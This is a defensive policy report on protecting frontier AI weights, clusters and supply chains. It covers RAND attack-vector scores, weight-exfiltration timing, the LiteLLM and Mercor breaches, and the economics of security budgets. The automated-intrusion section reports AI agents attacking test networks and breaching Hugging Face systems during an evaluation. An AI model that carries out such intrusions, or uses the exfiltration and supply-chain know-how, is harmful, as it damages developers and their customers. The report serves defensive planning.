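Attackers can also bypass the trucks, buildings and staff and break into the training cluster over a network. Whether the supply chain is an easier route depends on what the attacker wants, even if a warehouse is less well defended than a server that holds model weights.

### What a direct attack gains

The most valuable thing an attacker can steal is a copy of the weights. A company can replace a stolen server and change a stolen password, but it can't get a copied model back. The copy does lose much of its value once better models appear.

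An intruder can also sabotage a training run. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples loses about $4.6 million in value for every idle day. If an intruder wipes its control software and engineers need three days to restore it, the developer loses about $14 million, plus the work done since the last checkpoint. Secretly corrupting the run can cost far more. If nobody notices for a month, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the intrusion and loses about $140 million of computing time. The loss is greater if it kept no such checkpoint or can't tell which ones are clean. Secret corruption is harder to carry out, though, because the change must be large enough to spoil the model and small enough to pass the developer's tests. The trade publication SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that altered weights could also make a finished model's output wrong, useless or dangerous.

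Stealing computing time does less harm. An intruder who ran jobs on 1% of the cluster for a month would take computing time worth about $1.4 million, and the loss would end once someone shut the jobs down.

### What RAND's experts thought feasible in 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* rates 38 attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table shows 12 of the 38 vectors.

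| Route | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Tricking someone into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Using a known flaw that the victim has not fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Network | Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Tampering with services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Tampering with outside code in the victim's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
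| Supply chain | Breaching a supplier that has the victim's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human | Bribery and other willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human | Planting a candidate for a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Leaving an infected device for staff to plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical | Getting to a sensitive machine in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
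| Physical | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network is the easiest route for an amateur or a lone professional. An amateur has roughly an even chance of making progress with a trick or an unfixed flaw, while no supply-chain or human vector scores above 1 at that level. A criminal syndicate has more options, since tampering with outside code scores 4 at its level, the same as bribery and one point below tricking someone into giving access.

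We can't use the scores to rank the routes for the strongest states, because 20 of the 38 vectors score 5 at that level, including all five human ones. Military takeover scores only 2, although a strong army could seize most data centres. RAND asked its experts to consider an attacker's willingness to go ahead as well as the chance of success, and it expects a military attack to provoke serious retaliation.

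An attack can score high without getting the attacker the weights, because RAND counts it as successful if it directly helps towards stealing them, and a theft takes several steps. Three independent steps that each score 4 would all succeed only 22% to 51% of the time. The scores may also overstate an attacker's chances against frontier developers. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, but wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already be applying the measures of its lower security levels. On the other hand, the scores could be too low, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

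All the scores are expert judgements that RAND's researchers collected in interviews and workshops, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts largely agreed about ordinary network attacks, but their opinions of supply-chain, human and physical attacks varied widely. Comparing network attacks with the other routes therefore depends on some of RAND's least certain scores.

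RAND also marked seven of the 38 vectors, including social engineering and tampering with AI software, as ones that could change very rapidly. Its 2026 study covered a different kind of theft, that of insights, so it did not update the scores. Since 2024, criminals have shown how far tampered AI software can spread, and AI models have become able to carry out long intrusions in tests.

### Copying a trillion parameters

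An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) and stores each in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

time to copy = size in bits ÷ bits per second

Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

A developer can therefore protect its weights by limiting how fast data can leave the network, which gives defenders more time to notice a theft. If monitoring has a 3% chance of detecting the copying on any given day, an intruder who needs 93 days has about a 6% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 13 minutes will almost certainly finish. The model will also be three months older by the time the slower intruder has copied it.

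He can cut the time to about 46 days by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality. He can also look for a connection that the developer forgot to limit, such as the management network, so the developer should test every connection regularly. One expert told RAND that classified networks that were supposed to be isolated still had about 300 unintended communications a year.

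A tight limit on outgoing data suits a training cluster better than a popular chatbot. If 100,000 people are reading answers at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, the service sends out 160 megabits a second. At that rate, an attacker could send out the whole model in about 14 hours. The developer can reduce this risk by passing all answers through a separate machine that checks that they are ordinary text. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require full read access to its weights, so developers can use interfaces that resist copying.

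Some secrets are too small for a limit on outbound data to matter. A typical encryption key has 256 bits and would take less than a thousandth of a second to send at 1 megabit a second. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key to it. RAND describes a similar use for side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power consumption, sound or radio emissions. These attacks can be fast enough to steal a key, though many people consider them too slow for stealing whole weights.

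Limits on outbound traffic also don't protect against the removal of a disk, because its data never crosses the network. A terabyte fits on a drive about the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a courier can take it almost anywhere in a day or two. RAND cites several companies that disposed of drives without properly destroying the data. Encryption, searches at the door and supervised destruction of drives help prevent such leaks.

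Algorithmic insights can leak in the same way, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that looking at a screen may be enough to learn them. A page describing a training method would take about a fortieth of a second to send, even over the limited connection.

### Mercor and the tampered library

Mercor is a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed a breach that began with third-party software (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

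The software was LiteLLM, a free library for connecting applications to AI services. In March a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in it that collected passwords and access keys. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, the attackers used a maintainer's stolen login to publish two malicious versions, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. Programmers typically download the library millions of times a day, and even one million a day would mean about 28,000 downloads in that time. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the malicious versions may have exposed login details from more than 2,500 organisations.

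Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data. Copying four terabytes at 1 megabit a second would take about a year, so if the claim is true, Mercor probably had no effective limit on outgoing data.

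The most sensitive material may have belonged to Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed the methods leading developers use to train their models, though nobody has confirmed this. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether its training data had leaked. There is no public report that the hackers obtained any developer's weights.

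Mercor seems to have recovered quickly. By July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). A customer whose training method leaked could not recover in the same way, because it could not make the method secret again.

In 2024 RAND gave a criminal syndicate a 20% to 40% chance of breaching a supplier that has the victim's information. The Mercor case does not prove this estimate too low, because the estimate is for an attack on one chosen target. TeamPCP spread its code to thousands of companies, and the attackers could then see whether any of them worked for a frontier developer. Attackers are much more likely to breach at least one supplier among thousands than a single supplier chosen in advance.

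LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. The company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but did not cancel the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malicious version was available for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

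This time the attacker appears to have wanted computing power. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach. The security company Wiz said this matched LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on stolen cloud accounts and leave the owners to pay. According to Martin, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

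In both attacks, the malicious versions disappeared within hours. A developer that waited a week before installing new versions of outside code would have avoided them. This rule would need an exception for urgent security fixes, which an engineer could review by hand. Waiting would not help against malicious code that goes undetected for months, so the machines that hold weights should run as little outside code as possible.

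### Six routes compared

The entries in this table are judgements based on RAND's scores and the cases described so far. They describe typical attacks, so a particular attack may differ.

| Route | What the attacker gains | Who can do it | Time needed | Secrecy | How the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked load | Hardware to sell, or a delay for the buyer | Cargo thieves | Days or weeks to plan, hours to carry out | Ends when the load is overdue | Claims insurance and orders replacements |
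| Altered component | Hidden access, or a means of sabotage | Mostly states | Months or years | Can last for years | Finds and replaces every affected part |
| Site strike | A halted run and lost capacity | Armed forces; saboteurs can attack power lines | Minutes, once in range | None about the damage, sometimes about the attacker | Moves work elsewhere and rebuilds over months |
| Recruited insider | Weights, insights or a way in | Intelligence services, competitors, criminals | Months to recruit | Months or years | Removes access, but cannot recall what was copied |
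| Supplier's software | Passwords and keys, or the supplier's own data | Criminal groups and states | Hours to spread, longer to exploit | Hours if the code is public, otherwise perhaps years | Removes the code and changes every exposed key |
| Direct intrusion | Weights, sabotage or computing time | Lone professionals against weak networks, states against strong ones | Weeks to years | Lasts until monitoring detects it | Cleans the systems and restores a checkpoint, but cannot recall weights |

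The routes differ more clearly in how far a developer can recover from them than in their cost. With money and time, a developer can replace stolen hardware and rebuild a data hall, but it can't undo the theft of weights or insights, whichever route the thief took. A route that looks cheap and amateurish may therefore deserve more attention than a spectacular one if it lets the thief copy files.

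### Is the supply chain the easier way in?

For an attacker who wants money, the supply chain is usually the better route, because stolen servers are far easier to sell than stolen weights. In RAND's example of an armed break-in, the robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and also took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The main exception is LLMjacking, which earns money over the network and requires neither a truck nor a warehouse contact, although in October the stolen logins still came through the supply chain, from tampered software.

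Disruption is also easier from outside. Someone with a rifle may be able to cut a site's power, whereas an intruder who wants to stop the cluster must first get into its management network or control systems. A state at peace may still choose intrusion because it is less likely to be identified that way.

The claim is much weaker for weights. Somebody who tampers with a component or a library usually gets access to one part of the victim's network, and then has to extend that access, find the weights, decrypt them and get them out. Even as a first step, tampering is not clearly easier than social engineering. On RAND's scores, a syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding through outside code and more than 80% through social engineering.

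States may need the supply chain most when they cannot attack a target directly. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had to reach machines that were not connected to the internet, so the attackers needed an indirect route. According to press reports that RAND cites, they set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant, and attacked five of its suppliers beforehand.

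The theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management also began at a supplier. Attackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to enter the agency's network, where they obtained tens of millions of background-check records.

Sometimes an attacker can get everything it wants through one supplier. American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it for decades to obtain secret information from dozens of countries. An attacker who compromised a cloud company that hosts a model could similarly get the weights, because they are already on its servers. A developer should therefore ask what an intruder at each supplier could reach immediately. A supplier that stores weights needs defences as strong as the developer's own, but a furniture supplier does not.

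### Automated intrusion

Cheaper digital attacks could change this comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built two simulated networks for the models to attack: a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and an industrial control system that takes seven.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that models got further when the testers let them use more computing, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same improvement. An attacker can therefore get better results by paying for more computing, without waiting for a new model, but each further improvement of the same size costs about ten times as much as the last.

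By May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be chance. The progress of the field is clearer. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains are not limited to one family of models.

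These tests are easier than a real attack on a frontier developer. The models started with access to the network, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains. AISI adds that the tests had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and gave the models no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The results also do not show that a model could copy a terabyte past an outbound data limit.

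AI agents have also broken into a real company. During an OpenAI security evaluation in July 2026, they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and reached five customer datasets but did not affect its models, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

Automation may make software supply-chain attacks more dangerous. AISI's tests begin with a foothold inside a network, and malicious code like that in LiteLLM supplies the logins needed to get one. A criminal group with logins from 2,500 organisations could not explore all their networks by hand. If AI agents can, the group no longer has to choose which victims to pursue.

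Cheaper attacks matter most to attackers with little money. In the earlier example, the cargo crew had a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing weights worth $50 million to it, so an attempt was worth $50,000 on average but cost $1 million. If AI agents cut the cost below $50,000, an attempt would be profitable on average, leaving aside the risk of punishment. Most attempts would fail, but a developer would face many more of them.

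An intelligence service would gain little from the lower cost alone. Suppose its remote intrusion has a 15% chance of success, costs $10 million and carries an expected punishment of $20 million, leaving a net expected gain of $120 million. Cutting the cost to $1 million raises the gain to only $129 million, still below the $160 million expected from a recruited insider. If AI also raises the chance of success to 20%, the gain becomes $179 million, and the service switches to the intrusion. Automation could also ease its shortage of skilled teams, so that it could attempt both.

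Defenders can use the same models to search their own networks for weaknesses. They know their systems better than an attacker does, and they can test without hiding. But they still have to repair what they find. An attacker needs only one opening, and a repair that interrupts a training run may wait for weeks.

Automation therefore makes direct intrusion more attractive against a developer with an ordinary network. It changes less for weights on an isolated network, because an AI agent cannot reach a network it has no connection to. Somebody still has to carry in a device, alter a component or recruit an employee. As software gets better at breaking into connected systems, developers have more reason to isolate their weights, which will give attackers more reason to approach the people and suppliers who have access to the isolated network.

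## Divide the security budget

Guards, background checks, spare transformers and isolated networks all come out of the same budget, and the developer has to spend it before the attacker acts. The attacker can look at fences and cameras, read job advertisements for security staff and question contractors before deciding where to strike. An appendix to a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describes the same order of events for terrorism. The government makes investments too large to hide, the terrorist decides whether to attack, and the government then limits the damage using what its earlier spending made possible.

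Game theorists study a related problem called Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders simultaneously divide their troops among several battlefields. Many Blotto games have only very complicated solutions, because each side has to keep the other guessing. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a very simple solution always exists when the defender commits its resources first and the attacker then picks a site.

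### Lower the attacker's best option

The developer should start with the target that offers the attacker the highest expected gain, because protecting one he would not have chosen does nothing to stop him. It should spend on that target until it is no more attractive than the next one. It then has to protect both together, because strengthening only one would send him to the other. It adds further targets in the same way until the money runs out. At that point, the attacker finds all the protected targets equally attractive and the unprotected ones less so.

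Suppose an intelligence service expects to gain 100 from recruiting staff who can reach the weights, 40 from disabling the site and 10 from stealing shipments. These values are invented. Each unit that the developer spends on a target halves the service's expected gain from it, so after *x* units:

remaining gain = initial gain ÷ 2^*x*

The developer has six units to spend.

| Division (staff, site, shipments) | Gain from staff | Gain from site | Gain from shipments | Best option |
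|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on staff (6, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal shares (2, 2, 2) | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| In proportion to value (4, 1.6, 0.4) | 6.3 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 13.2 |
| Equalised (about 3.55, 2.23, 0.23) | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 | 8.55 |

Spending in proportion to value protects the staff route so heavily that the service attacks the site instead. To equalise the service's gains across the three routes, the developer first spends 1.32 units on staff, which lowers the gain from that route from 100 to 40, the same as for the site. Spending two more units on each of these routes lowers both gains to 10, the value of the shipments. The developer then divides the remaining 0.68 units equally among all three. With a budget below 5.32 units, the developer should leave the shipments unprotected.

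When several targets are equally attractive to an attacker, the developer can spend very slightly less on protecting the one whose loss would do the least damage, probably a shipment, so that the attacker chooses it.

The gap between 13.2 and 8.55 matters most when the service could use its people elsewhere. If the same team could gain 10 by targeting a competitor, only equalising would make the competitor the better target. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) calls this alternative the attacker's opportunity cost. As it rises, the best level of protection first rises, because a slightly reluctant attacker is worth deterring, and then falls, because a very reluctant one will probably stay away anyway.

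Nobody outside the service knows what it really values. Bier's paper summarises a model she developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender has only a range of guesses about what the attacker wants. The defender cannot make the targets exactly equally attractive to the attacker, so it divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each protected target prevents the same expected loss. Some targets may still warrant no spending. Bier's example is a rule that guaranteed every American state 0.75% of certain counter-terrorism grants, under which Wyoming received more per person than New York. Overprotecting a minor target wastes money and can also push the attacker towards a more valuable one. A developer that guarantees every department a share of the security budget risks the same mistake.

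A rough estimate of the values is better than none. If the staff route were really worth 400 to the service, the best division would put 4.7 units there instead of 3.55, so a fourfold error changes the spending by little more than one unit. But if the spending stayed at 3.55, the service's best option would be worth 34 instead of 16.

Bier also finds that a defender usually does better to announce its defences than to hide them, because attackers can't avoid a well-defended target if they don't know it's defended. She makes exceptions for protection that covers only some targets, such as air marshals on a few flights, and for attackers who don't know where the valuables are. A developer might therefore publicise that no single person can copy the weights, but keep quiet about which trucks carry a second tracker.

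### Change one assumption at a time

The service in the example can switch between targets. If spies instead want only the weights, saboteurs only the site and thieves only the shipments, nobody switches, and the developer should compare its own losses rather than the attackers' gains. A developer that expects to lose 100 through its staff, 100 at the site and 10 in shipments does best to spend three units on staff, three on the site and none on shipments. Its total expected loss is then 35, against 38.5 with the equalised division from the table. Most developers face both attackers who can switch targets and attackers who want only one, so they should check a proposed budget against each kind.

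Some measures protect several targets at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers spending on intelligence and border defence, which can protect every site. For a developer, checking the identity of contractors helps against both spies and saboteurs. If each unit spent on such a measure halved the service's gain from staff and from the site, the developer would spend about 1.3 units on staff alone, 3.3 on the shared measure and 1.3 on shipments. The service's gain from its best option would then fall to about 4. The shared measure is worth buying as long as it costs less than the two separate measures it replaces.

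Shared measures are particularly useful when there are many similar targets. In Bier's model, a defender with a very large number of equally valuable targets should leave them all unprotected, because an attack on any one is too unlikely to justify the cost of protecting it. A developer that receives thousands of ordinary deliveries should not buy an escort for each, but it can cover them all with a rule that staff confirm every carrier by telephone.

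Finally, some defences work only when they are complete. For example, a single forgotten connection means that a network is no longer isolated. Suppose that protecting the staff route costs five units, and that spending less achieves nothing, but spending all five cuts the service's gain from that route from 100 to about 3. With six units, the developer should buy this protection and spend the last unit on the site, which reduces the service's best option to 20. With four units, the developer can't afford the protection, and the service's best option stays at 100 however the developer divides the money. The developer would do better to save until next year, or to keep its weights with a cloud company that already has the protection.

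### How large the budget should be

The calculations so far take the budget as given. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, proposed a well-known model of how large it should be in 2002. A company would lose *L* in a breach, and the chance of a breach is *v*, so its expected loss is *v* × *L*. If it spends *z* on security, the chance falls to *S*(*z*). It chooses *z* to maximise:

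net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

The company should stop spending when another dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that enough money can bring the chance as close to zero as the company likes. For two families of curves that fit these assumptions, they prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. Their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) summarises the result as advice to spend only a small fraction of the expected loss.

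The percentage applies to the expected loss, not to the value of the asset. If a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is $200 million and the spending limit is about $74 million. The best amount to spend may be much lower. The next table shows this for protection that halves the risk each time the developer spends a fixed sum.

| Cost of each halving | Best total spending | Share of expected loss |
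|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $38 million | 19% |
| $51 million | $74 million | 37% |
| $140 million | Nothing | 0% |

If protection is very effective, the developer needs little of it, and if it is very ineffective, it isn't worth buying.

The limit does not hold for every curve that fits Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs a curve that fits and can justify spending up to half of the expected loss. When he drops a technical requirement about the curve's smoothness, the share can approach 100%. His examples involve threats that money can remove completely. Suppose $190 million would eliminate the $200 million expected loss, and each dollar up to that point removes an equal part of the risk. The developer should then spend the whole $190 million, or 95% of the expected loss. Hausken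 had earlier found counterexamples by changing the assumptions more, so that the first dollars achieve little and later ones much more.

Mathematicians have since shown that the limit holds if each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Spending on staff training may meet this condition, but spending on isolating a network probably does not, because closing the last connection can reduce risk more than closing all the others.

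The model also ignores the attacker's response. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who sees how strong the defences are and then decides how many attempts to make. In one illustration, a breach costs the company 10 and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs him 1 and has a 75% chance of success if the company spends nothing on security. As the company's spending rises to about 3.7, he makes more attempts to compensate. With further spending he cuts back, and at about 6.9 he gives up. Ebel and Mitra call this amount the price of deterrence.

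With the same figures, the company would spend only about 1.7 under Gordon and Loeb's method. Once the attacker responded, the company's spending and expected loss would total 8.6, so spending 6.9 to deter him is cheaper. Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending is generally substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts. Deterring a state may still be unaffordable. If success is worth 100 times as much to the state as an attempt costs, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success to about 1% per attempt to deter it.

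The 37% limit is therefore most useful for gradual improvements against attackers who don't adapt much. When a proposal exceeds the limit, managers should ask whether the measure removes a threat completely or deters attackers, because either could justify the extra cost.

A security budget that suits a company's owners may be too small to protect the public. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden back door in a model for use in a war. The company's profits do not suffer in peacetime, so it has little reason to pay for protection. If the $1 billion theft would also cost the public $9 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion and the 37% limit would be about $740 million, ten times the limit based on the company's losses alone.

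### Scores and ranked lists

Many organisations set their priorities with a simpler formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

They score each asset on threat, vulnerability and consequence, multiply the three scores, and protect the assets with the highest products first. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this method in 2008, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. He objected, among other things, that the scores are subjective and ambiguous. Threat is especially hard to score because an attacker responds to the defences. In the worked example, the threat to the site depends on how much the developer has spent on staff security.

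The formula can also fail when threat and vulnerability are correlated. Suppose attackers will strike half of a company's sites and are certain to succeed there, while the other half face no attack and would withstand one. The average threat and the average vulnerability are both 0.5, so the formula implies that the company will lose a quarter of its sites, when it will actually lose half.

To divide the budget, a planner needs to know how much it costs to reduce each risk, as well as having accurate risk scores. If halving a risk of 100 costs 50 units and halving a risk of 40 costs five, the money is better spent on the smaller risk, where each unit spent prevents four units of expected loss rather than one. The planner also can't simply add up the scores of separate assets. Losing one of two power lines may do no harm if the other can carry the full load, but losing both stops the data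 centre.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) avoids this problem by modelling the whole network. The defender chooses which parts to protect, the attacker destroys whatever causes the most damage, and the operator then runs what is left as well as it can. A ranked list cannot reproduce the defender's choices, because the best pair of assets to protect may not include the best single one. In the paper's example, a town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but a town with two would station both elsewhere.

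They tested the method on a model electricity grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour. The best defence reduced this to $421,000 and protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. A planner might naturally protect all four and then choose the best four others, but the worst remaining attack would then cost $538,000 an hour, almost 28% more than with the best defence.

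A data-centre operator could model its transformers, pumps and cables in the same way, and measure how much computing survives each attack. Brown and colleagues make the cautious assumption that the attacker knows the whole system, but the optimistic one that protected parts cannot fail. In 2006 they could solve the full three-step problem only for modest networks, and a large campus might still need a simplified model.

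They also warn that efficient supply chains are fragile, because companies save money by removing alternative routes. Restoring a few may be cheap. For example, a developer might approve a second supplier of optical cables before the first fails to deliver.

### Security levels as single purchases

Under RAND's security levels, a developer has to put the whole set of measures in place rather than spend unit by unit, because one open route to the weights can make the other measures useless.

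The worked example understates this problem because it includes only one route to the weights. Suppose there are four, each worth 100 to the service. If the developer spends all six units on one route, the other three are still worth 100, whereas spreading the units evenly reduces all four to about 35. Halving the value of the service's best option takes four units instead of one, because every route has to be halved. A security level is useful because it lists the routes that a developer has to close to a similar standard. For example, a developer should prevent any single administrator from copying the weights before it pays to shield its walls against eavesdropping.

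But the levels measure only protection against theft, so the developer cannot use them alone to decide whether moving up a level is worth more than a spare electrical transformer. It can compare the two by treating each move up a level as a single purchase. If a theft would cost $1 billion and moving to SL3 would reduce the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%, the move is worth up to $60 million a year. If the move costs $40 million a year, its net benefit is up to $20 million a year, which the developer can compare with the net benefit of better protection for its sites or shipments.

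A half-finished level has some value too. An employee acting alone may know only one way to copy the weights, and closing that route would stop him even if a state could find another. The developer should therefore begin each level with measures that work on their own, such as limits on outgoing data, and leave those that depend on other measures until last.

### Four rival priorities

People who agree that frontier AI needs better protection still disagree about where the money should go first.

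Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, wants the United States to prepare for SL5 before the need arises. Chips, buildings and procedures that can withstand the most capable states take years to develop, so a government that waited for a dangerous model would start too late. Nevo calls the aim optionality, meaning that the country would develop the tools now and decide later how widely to use them. The argument is stronger because theft can't be undone. Its main weakness is that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, while the weights inside them would gradually become outdated.

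The case for protecting insights and staff first is that a stolen idea can improve every later model a thief builds, and many basic measures for staff are cheap. But ideas are the hardest asset to keep secret, because researchers change jobs and competitors make the same discoveries. Spending on protecting them therefore brings good returns at first, but much poorer returns once security rules begin to slow research.

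The American Security Project prioritises keeping data centres running, because an outage could disrupt the public services and infrastructure that depend on them. It calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing capacity by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences. The $2 billion figure is weakly supported, because its source is a property adviser's guide to the cost of building data centres. The $500 billion would improve resilience only if operators kept some of the new capacity free, and the American Security Project puts the available share at about 1%. Its argument is strongest for companies that serve hospitals, banks or governments, and weaker for a developer that only trains models.

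Supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls reduce the value of everything else an attacker might steal. Stolen insights, for example, are of little use to a rival without enough chips to train new models. The controls do much less to prevent a rival from using stolen weights, which takes only a few servers. An individual developer can also do little about chip diversion, since it buys chips and does not sell them.

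These priorities conflict less when each organisation pays for what it controls. Governments can enforce export rules, and cloud operators can make their sites resilient. The developer must still choose between protecting weights and protecting insights, because it pays for both. Thieves could get either through staff, so the developer should start with measures that protect both, such as vetting and a safe way to report bribes. After that, the choice depends on which theft would do more harm. The weights should come first if criminals could use the model to cause mass casualties, but insights deserve more of the budget if the main danger is a well-equipped competitor a few months behind.

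### An order of spending

The table applies these arguments to each kind of organisation. The items in its third row take years to finish, so work on them has to begin at the same time as work on the first row.

| Timing | Developer | Cloud operator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, because it is cheap | In-person identity checks, two-person approval, a reporting line, daily off-site checkpoints | Separate management and control networks, firmware checks, an emergency plan with the fire service | Threat warnings to companies, random checks on buyers of exported chips |
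| Next, as complete sets | The next security level for weights, separated knowledge for the few most valuable insights | The same level in every hall that holds customers' frontier weights, tested recovery at a second site | More investigators for diversion, shared testing of hardware samples |
| Start now, ready in years | Chips with stronger built-in protection, cleared staff, safer sites | Spare transformers, new sites, alternative suppliers | A supply-chain map, pilot SL5 sites |
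| Only with a special reason | Escorts for ordinary deliveries, an idle second cluster | Underground halls far from any war | A full-scale SL5 site before the pilots have worked |

A developer should not let the daily checkpoint wait for the rest of its security programme. The next security level will probably take most of the new money. A developer that can't afford all of that level should reduce the number of places that hold weights until it can protect the rest. Long-term work can begin with a few engineers who negotiate with chip companies, so the first year need not be expensive. The developer should repeat the calculation whenever a new model appears or a defence is finished, because either may change the attacker's best option.

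A cloud operator should spend first on securing its management network, because an intruder there could reach many customers at once. It should then find out which customers keep frontier weights on its servers and put those weights in a few well-protected halls, since raising every hall to the same standard would spread the money too thinly. Concentrating the weights makes those halls more attractive to spies and saboteurs, so the operator also needs a second site far enough away to escape the same attack. Electrical transformers take so long to arrive that the operator should order them before it has finished comparing other defences.

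A government should pay for protection that benefits the public more than the company that buys it. It can also take account of attacks that one company's security diverts to another. Bier shows that separate owners may spend too much in total when each tries to divert the attacker, while a central planner counts all their losses. Companies spend too little when one company's security also protects others, as when it repairs a flaw in shared software, because each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Public money for such repairs is therefore likely to be well spent.

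Nevo recommends small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. They would test the technology and train staff, and could also protect a model found to be dangerous only after training. They are worth funding even if the government never builds a full-scale site. The supply-chain map should also come early, and Nevo wants it to include shipping routes and places where someone could tamper with the goods.

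Nevo also proposes a national reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Chips are a poor choice for it because they lose their value quickly, while transformers, pumps and cooling parts age much more slowly.

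## Assign responsibility and test the defences

Security work won't get done, even if it is funded, when the organisation responsible for it thinks the task belongs to someone else. At least six kinds of organisation share the work of protecting a training cluster. One company may play several of these roles, and contracts determine most of how the work is divided.

| Organisation | What it controls | What it normally answers for | What it normally leaves to others |
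|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs, firmware signatures, keys inside the chips | Genuine products and security updates | Installing the updates |
| Carrier | The load between two loading docks | Delivery, up to a limit on compensation | Delay to the cluster, tampering that leaves no mark |
| Landlord | Building, doors, power, cooling | Agreed hours of operation, guarded entrances | The servers, the power lines beyond the fence |
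| Cloud operator | Servers, management network, technicians | Working machines, separation between customers | Customers' passwords and backups |
| AI developer | Weights, checkpoints, insights, its own staff | Promises to customers and regulators | The security of its suppliers' suppliers |
| State | Police, intelligence, export rules | Warnings and law enforcement | Sites and shipments it knows nothing about |

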